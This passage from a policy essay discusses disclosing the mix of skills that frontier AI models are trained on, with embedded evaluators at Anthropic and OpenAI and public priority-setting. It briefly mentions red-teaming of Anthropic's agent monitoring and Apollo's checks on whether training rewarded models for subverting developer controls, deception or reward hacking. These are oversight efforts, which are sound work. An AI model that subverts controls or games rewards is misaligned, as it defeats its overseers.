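| Belfield's list | The public, with sensitive details for governments only | Before training | No, it covers pre-training data |
| Disclosure of training on reasoning | The public, or an independent evaluator | At regular intervals or with each model | No, but it would reveal something about graders |
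| Apollo's training-run assessments | Outside assessors | During training | Yes |
| Charnock and colleagues' embedded assessments | Assessors inside the company, who report to the public | Continuously, with quarterly reports | Yes, as something assessors could access |
| Plan A | Everyone | As the research happens | Only by implication |

These proposals are all mainly about safety. An assessor with access to every environment could work out the mix, but might have no reason to do so and might not be allowed to publish it.

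### What METR could not ask

In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about the risks of their models. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of AI agents working inside the companies. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI, but METR learned from the trial how hard it is to get the kind of information it thought companies should share.

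METR had to justify its questions by showing an obvious link to misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It could ask whether a model was built to reason in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs were not. According to Planned Obsolescence, it could not ask them to "describe your training process in detail". A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without having the blueprints.

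Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people saw the material, they raised points that the group hadn't considered.

Under those rules, METR probably couldn't have asked about the environment mix either. The question would be precise and easy to answer, but the share of training spent on accounting has no obvious connection to misalignment. An evaluator can ask about skills only if its agreement with the company covers them.

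METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges other limits of the trial. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have dropped out without the public knowing. Companies could redact that information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central to its assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

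### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have long worked on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first case in frontier AI was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An assessor on site can follow up a surprising answer by inspecting the system or asking employees, which METR's questionnaire didn't allow.

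In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives information about compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. Evaluators will see such information instead and report their conclusions and evidence about risk. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the reports. However, the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

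An episode from that autumn shows why it helps to have someone read the private version. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the confidential version the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer could describe its environment mix in the same technically correct way, for example by calling medicine "one of our seven main training areas" when it received 2% of the compute, and only someone who had seen the figures could object.

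OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that the company announced on November 16 with four organisations are narrower:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample the model's attempts and test versions saved along the way, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
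- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's controls, using selected training data and records of how staff intervened.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

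Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to staff. She says talking to employees is useful because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

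OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the power to halt a release.

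METR's staff at OpenAI may come closer than any other outsiders to seeing how a frontier model's training is divided among skills. By sampling attempts from the largest run, they could estimate how many involved coding or office work. But their job is to look for misbehaviour, and OpenAI would probably treat an unpublished mix as confidential. The simplest way to change this would be for OpenAI to publish a short statement of the mix, and for the next agreement to add one question asking the assessor to check the statement against the company's records.

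### A one-page disclosure for an invented model

The table below shows what such a statement might contain. The developer, the model and all the figures are invented. In this example, the developer used three times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its previous model and reviewed every environment before training.

| Kind of work | Share of compute | Share for the previous model | Part of this compute spent on bought environments | Environments flagged as faulty |
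|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 38% | 45% | 20% | 6% |
| Office work | 27% | 15% | 70% | 16% |
| Mathematics and science | 14% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Computer security | 8% | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| Behaviour and safety | 6% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Medicine | 5% | 4% | 90% | 12% |
| Everything else | 2% | 6% | 40% | 8% |

Office work has become a higher priority. Its share rose from 15% to 27% while total compute tripled, so it received 5.4 times as much compute as before (0.27 × 3 ÷ 0.15). Coding's share fell by seven percentage points, but it still received about 2.5 times as much compute. A reader who didn't know the total had tripled might think the developer had cut back on coding, so the form needs to include the total as well as the shares.

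About 36% of total compute went to bought environments. In medicine the figure was 90%, so outside firms and the doctors they hired wrote most of the material that taught the model what good care looks like. A medical association could reasonably ask who those doctors were. A union of bookkeepers could ask what the office tasks rewarded, and whether the model had practised helping a junior colleague or only closing the books by itself. The table doesn't contain the answer to either question, but it would make it harder for the developer to give a vague reply.

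The table doesn't show which office jobs the model practised, or whether it became good at them. Someone worried about hacking might look at the 8% for computer security and miss that the 38% for coding may have added more to the model's hacking ability. No way of dividing up the compute would solve this problem, because a skill learned as a by-product of other training has no row of its own. The developer could add a short list of the side effects it expected, the tests it ran for them and the results.

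The column for faults could also mislead, because a developer that checks its environments carefully might flag 16% of them, while a careless competitor flags 2% and looks better. The form should therefore state how many environments the developer reviewed and how, and an assessor should recheck a sample.

Developers could also manipulate the categories. If the developer in this example moved half of its security practice into coding to play down its work on hacking, the table would show 42% for coding and 4% for security. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely verify a description of training data by examining the finished model, and that challenges may have to come from vendors or workers who know the description is wrong. An assessor with access could detect this by sampling. Nearly a tenth of the compute labelled as coding would really be security, so if the assessor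 drew 50 coding attempts at random, in proportion to the compute they used, the chance of finding no security work among them would be less than 1%.

A subtler trick would be to run thousands of medical tasks that the model could already solve. The developer could then publicize a higher share for medicine, but the model would learn almost nothing because every attempt would earn the same score. The form could prevent this by counting only the compute spent on groups of attempts whose scores differ. The training software already has those scores, so the extra work would be small.

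The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as a large training dataset, and information that someone can pass on in a sentence or two. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them, but it can't take back a short piece of information once a competitor has learned it. Apollo puts the sources of reinforcement learning data in this second, more sensitive group, and the environment mix belongs there too.

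But how much a competitor gains depends on how detailed the disclosure is. A list of 200 subjects with the exact share for each would help competitors see what a leading developer thinks will work. Seven broad categories, rounded to the nearest percentage point, would reveal little beyond what companies already put in their advertising. Waiting six months to publish would make the disclosure even less useful to competitors, but the bookkeepers would lose six months in which to object or retrain. It makes more sense to publish the broad shares promptly and show the full list only to assessors.

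Broad shares would also be little use to attackers. Describing particular faults could be more dangerous, because it might show criminals which shortcuts the model had learned. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is reasonable when they find a broken grader, but the company would need to explain, rather than fix, a choice to spend five times as much compute on office work as on medicine.

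## Public input into which skills come first

Public input gives people outside the company a say in which skills a model is trained on before the decision is final. If the company only explains its choice after training, the people affected have no say in it. Public input can be as weak as an online survey or as strong as a vote that the company has promised to obey.

### From answering a survey to casting a binding vote

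The best-known scale for telling these apart comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A ladder of citizen participation*, defined participation as a redistribution of power to people whom political and economic decisions had left out. She took her examples from three federal programmes on urban renewal, poverty and run-down city districts. Her ladder has eight rungs, and each has an equivalent in AI training:

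| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it could look like for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A "citizens' panel" endorses a training plan that is already final |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The company offers worried bookkeepers a course on accepting AI |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The company publishes its environment mix |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | It surveys people about the skills they want |
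| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few bookkeepers join an advisory council, and the company decides |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A union and the company negotiate the priorities for office work |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A public panel decides how to use a fixed share of training |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A public body sets the whole mix |

Arnstein called consultation on its own "a sham" because it doesn't guarantee that citizens' views will be taken into account. She admitted that her ladder, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens, is a simplification. A higher rung isn't always better; few people, for example, would want citizens to vote on how many times a model attempts each training task.

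A company could consult the public thoroughly on a model's values or behaviour without learning anything about which skills people want it to have first. Asking whether a chatbot should discuss abortion, and in what tone, doesn't reveal whether people think a model should learn housing law before accounting. Skills and behaviour overlap in places. For example, an accounting environment that rewards a model for helping a junior colleague teaches both a skill and a way of behaving.

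### What AI companies have asked the public

OpenAI funded ten teams to experiment with "democratic inputs to AI". *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critical comment on the programme, describes an exercise in which people discussed with ChatGPT how it should respond to someone facing a decision about a pregnancy. The next steps were to condense their statements into "value cards", let participants vote on the cards, and eventually align a model with the values they shared.

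Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. This went further than a survey because Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution, but the rules again covered how the model should behave rather than which skills it should learn.

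OpenAI's later consultation, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), is the best documented. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

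OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the document, postponed others and rejected the rest. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, since OpenAI chose the prompts, reviewed the proposals internally, and did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists most of these limits itself.

The largest public input exercise came closest to asking which skills people want AI to have. Over one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries several questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* sorts each person's answer into one main category. About 19% wanted to do better work by handing over routine tasks, 14% personal growth or better health, another 14% help managing their lives, and 11% more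 free time. Of the 9% who hoped AI would solve large social problems, many mentioned medicine, such as earlier detection of cancer.

These answers describe the lives people want, and a developer would have to guess which skills would help. A parent who wants to leave work on time might benefit from a model that writes reports, plans meals or argues with the insurance company. The interviewer asked what people wanted, whether AI had delivered it and what they feared, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Nobody had to choose between skills, and everyone interviewed already used Claude. Anthropic has since started a regular survey, described in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), that also asks what people would ideally want from AI.

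None of these consultations is known to have asked people which skills a developer should train first.

### What 1,500 workers wanted AI to do

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, university researchers Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked something much closer to that question. They surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. They took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept only those that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month.

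Each worker began by talking aloud about their job and their views on AI. They then rated only the tasks they knew, after considering whether they enjoyed each one and whether they feared for their job. One scale, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), measured how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely. A second measured how much a person and the AI would need to work together. Separately, 52 AI experts judged how well the AI of early 2025 could do each task.

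For 46.1% of the tasks, the workers' average rating was above 3, which the researchers count as a positive attitude to automation. But if six people answer 4 and four answer 1, the average is 2.8, so the task counts as unwanted even though most of them would like it automated. Among those who gave a rating of at least 3, the most common reason, chosen by 69%, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, with positive averages for only 17.1% of their tasks. Several were happy for AI to organise their work but not to create it.

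Workers also tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership between person and machine. A developer could use these answers to decide which environments should reward a model for working with a person.

The researchers then compared these wishes with investment, using start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor, as a stand-in. An AI model matched each company with the tasks its product might do, and the matches were concentrated in software and business analysis. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. However, the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted automated and tasks they did not, so investors seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than acted against them.

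Existing use was also a poor guide to demand for automation. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's use in the winter of 2024–25, though some of them may employ few people.

The experts' ratings are now badly out of date because AI has improved since early 2025. The workers' wishes may have changed too, now that more of them have used AI agents or lost work to them. Shao and colleagues also warn that some people may have hidden their real opinions for fear of surveillance or job loss. Workers aren't the only people with a stake in a task, either. For example, a hospital clerk may enjoy sorting records that a patient wants the hospital to process faster.

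### How agent benchmarks compare with real jobs

Developers often train towards benchmarks, so it matters which jobs these cover. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They sampled the larger benchmarks and had an AI model assign each sampled task to the occupations and skills in O*NET. People checked 90 of the assignments, with about 90% agreement.

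Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks concentrated on two skills, finding information and working with computers, and largely left out dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

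Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. Vendors and developers have the same reason to prefer such tasks for training. But a count of public benchmark tasks doesn't measure the mix of environments used in training. Developers were already buying many environments for office work when Barber and Denain interviewed them. A model that programs well can also use that skill in many other jobs.

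Covering more of the economy would also not show whether people want the result. *JobBench* (2026) aims to align agents' work with "human will". It criticises several workplace benchmarks, including OpenAI's GDPval, for choosing tasks mainly by economic value and so "telling a replacement story".

### Kitcher's well-ordered science

Choosing which skills to train is similar to choosing which research to pursue, which philosophers argued over long before anyone trained an AI agent. Research money is limited, scientists know most about what is possible, and everyone else lives with the results. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, proposed the ideal of well-ordered science, in which researchers pursue the problems that an ideal conversation would endorse. *COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) quotes a definition in which this conversation embodies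 "all human points of view".

*Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out Kitcher's procedure for choosing a research agenda. People with different preferences learn about the science and about one another's needs, revise their views, and decide which problems matter most. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving each one. A neutral arbitrator uses both sets of judgements to draw up several possible agendas, and the group votes on them. Kitcher considers science well ordered if its agenda matches what such a group would have chosen, even if nobody carries out the procedure.

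According to a review in American Scientist, Kitcher contrasts this with several worse arrangements. Under internal elitism, scientists decide alone. Under external elitism, which he thinks is the current system, they decide together with their funders. Under vulgar democracy, the most popular projects win even if voters know nothing about them. His practical alternative is "enlightened democracy", in which scientists tutor a group drawn from every part of society before it decides.

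In AI, letting a post-training team set the mix of skills by itself would be internal elitism. External elitism would mean that the team decides together with the executives, investors and customers whose money it needs, which is a fair description of the frontier companies today.

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's arguments do not justify judging science by the results of an imaginary debate. *Well-Ordered Science’s Basic Problem* (2022) questions whether the ideal can guide action. Nobody has held the ideal conversation, so two developers with opposite priorities could each claim that it would favour theirs. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* argues that Kitcher takes too little account of how commerce has changed research. That objection is even more serious for frontier AI, where private companies do most of the work.

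Kitcher's division of labour, in which the public says what matters and experts say what is feasible, withstands these criticisms better than his ideal does. But finding out what the public would choose requires asking real people.

### How patients and clinicians rank research questions

The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative in Britain, has been doing this in medicine for about two decades. It brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition, and it has supported more than 200 of these partnerships. The guidebook of the James Lind Alliance (2021) describes the procedure:

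1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians agrees on the scope. A neutral adviser chairs it.
2. The group runs an open survey to find out what people want research to answer.
3. An information specialist sorts the replies, merges similar ones and rewrites them as clear questions.
4. The specialist checks the existing evidence and removes questions that research has already answered.
5. In a second survey, people pick the ten most important questions from a list of up to about 60 or 70.
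6. Between 12 and 30 patients, carers and clinicians meet for a day to discuss the top 25 or so. They rank them in small mixed groups, change groups and rank them again, then settle the final order together.
7. The partnership publishes the top ten and tries to persuade funders to pay for the research.

The process takes 12 to 18 months. Drug companies and researchers who don't treat patients can't vote, because both have other ways to influence research.

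Patients and clinicians have equal weight in the second survey, however many of each reply. Suppose 900 clinicians and 100 patients rank ten questions, and a question scores ten points for first place in a group's list, nine for second, and so on. A question that clinicians put first and patients put last gets 11 points (10 + 1), while one that both groups put fourth gets 14 (7 + 7) and ranks higher. If the organisers had added up individual votes instead, the clinicians would have determined the ranking almost entirely.

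Sometimes the groups' rankings differ too much to combine. In the partnership on type 2 diabetes, the steering group drew up a shortlist of 23 questions from the separate top tens of people with diabetes, their carers and healthcare professionals. It added one more question that black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked highly.

The results differ sharply from what researchers study. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with samples of clinical trials from about the same years. The table gives the figures as Crowe and colleagues later corrected them:

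| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Therapy, exercise, education, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Profit explains part of the gap, but non-commercial researchers also tested drugs twice as often as the partnerships asked for them. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of treatments such as psychological therapy. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the number of programming tasks in AI benchmarks. Researchers may also never think of some questions. The asthma partnership revealed strong interest in breathing exercises, and a funder then paid for a trial of them.

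It is less clear whether the lists usually change research. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten topics had been funded. They interviewed 20 people who had organised partnerships or used the results, and several had underestimated the work needed after publishing a list. Clinical researchers refused to join the steering group on Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically disputed, and seven years later no British research had addressed the group's priorities.

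### Adapting the method to AI skills

A partnership on housing could bring together tenants, landlords and housing advisers. AI developers and environment vendors would explain what is feasible but wouldn't vote. The opening survey would ask what people want AI to help with and what they would rather it left alone. *What are important areas where better technology would support women's health?* is a precedent for changing the question in this way. It followed the Alliance's main steps but asked clinicians and the public about needs that technology might meet.

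The evidence check would become a test of whether current models already have the skill. If a model can already draft a good reply to an eviction notice, that skill would come off the list. Some requests would turn out to be about price or access, and more training wouldn't help tenants who can't afford a capable model or don't know it exists.

Someone would then have to turn the chosen needs into training tasks. In a task where the model advises a simulated tenant with a damp flat and a court date, housing advisers could write the scoring criteria, and tenants could judge whether they would want the advice that scores well. They might notice, for example, that the criteria reward winning in court when most of them would prefer to settle and stay in their homes.

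The Alliance ranks questions within one condition, but a developer has to choose between fields such as housing, medicine and accounting. That would take a second stage, in which a panel drawn from the whole population compares the lists from each field. Kitcher's tutoring would be important here, since a nurse on the panel may know little about housing. The panel would also need to see the developer's current environment mix, or it might vote for something the developer was already doing.

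The developer could promise in advance to spend, say, 5% of its reinforcement learning compute on the panel's choices and to explain in writing any it couldn't train. This would give the panel delegated power over a small part of the training mix. Running the panel wouldn't cost much. By the guidebook's estimates, a partnership needs about 10 days from its adviser, 20 to 30 from the information specialist, and one or two days a week from a coordinator. Over 12 to 18 months, that comes to roughly 80 to 200 days of work, not counting the leader's time, participants' time and expenses.

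### Arguments for and against

People affected by a decision have a claim to be heard, and they also know things developers don't. A bookkeeper knows which parts of her work are drudgery and which parts let her notice fraud. The companies also have a practical reason to listen. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

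Public input is most useful where markets reflect people's wishes least. Markets reflect a bank's wishes far better than a tenant's, and an employer's wish to automate a task rather than the wishes of the employee who does it. A developer hardly needs a citizens' panel to learn that companies want invoices processed. One objection to public input is that markets already show which skills people want, because customers must give something up to pay for them, whereas survey respondents can ask for everything. That is a real weakness of surveys, and a good reason to make respondents rank skills against one another.

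The public also lacks expertise. Most people couldn't say whether a model would learn more about housing law from 500 simulated tenants or from general practice in reasoning. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes "epistocratic" ways of setting an AI's norms, which rely on experts, from democratic ones, and notes that the two can be combined. The public, like a legislature, could choose which needs the training should serve and leave the method to the developer. But the developer could call almost any training a contribution to the public's goals, so the panel would need tests of the finished model to find out whether tenants got better help.

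One objection to public input is that an AI could work out what people want without any meetings. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) discusses this idea for research agendas and argues, following Kitcher, that people form their values partly by deliberating. Even a correct guess would bypass the discussion in which a community decides what it cares about. AI could still help by summarising thousands of survey answers, as Anthropic's AI did.

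Arnstein would have worried more about consultations held for show. A company could publicise a consultation widely, adopt the suggestions it already liked, and use the exercise to fend off regulation. The consultations so far offer little protection against this, since the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. A company could make its consultation more credible by committing beforehand to publish the full results, respond to each priority by a set date, and give the panel control of a fixed share of training. If it refuses all three, people have good reason to doubt that their answers will matter.

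Another objection is that public consultation is slow. A partnership can take 18 months. In that time, a developer may release several models, and some of the skills on the list will no longer need training. There are quicker methods, such as Anthropic's week of interviews, but they leave out the discussion in which people change their minds. The objection is strong against consulting the public on individual tasks but much weaker for broad goals, since people will probably still need help with housing, illness and debt in two years. OpenAI announced its automated researcher about two and a half years before the target date, so even the slowest partnership would have had time to report.

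The hardest objection concerns people in other countries. A model trained in California may change the work of a bookkeeper in Nairobi, who can't vote in American elections and would have no seat on an American panel. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 consultation lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. A sample of 1,000 people that matched world population would include about 40 Americans, and it might well choose different skills. In Anthropic's interviews, people in low- and middle-income countries were quick to mention teacher shortages and the cost of private tutors.

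A worldwide panel could advise a developer now, with interpreters and payment for its members. Giving it binding power would be harder, because American legislators might object to foreigners directing an American company's training, and there is no world government to settle the dispute. But a company can promise part of its own computing power to anyone it likes, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.
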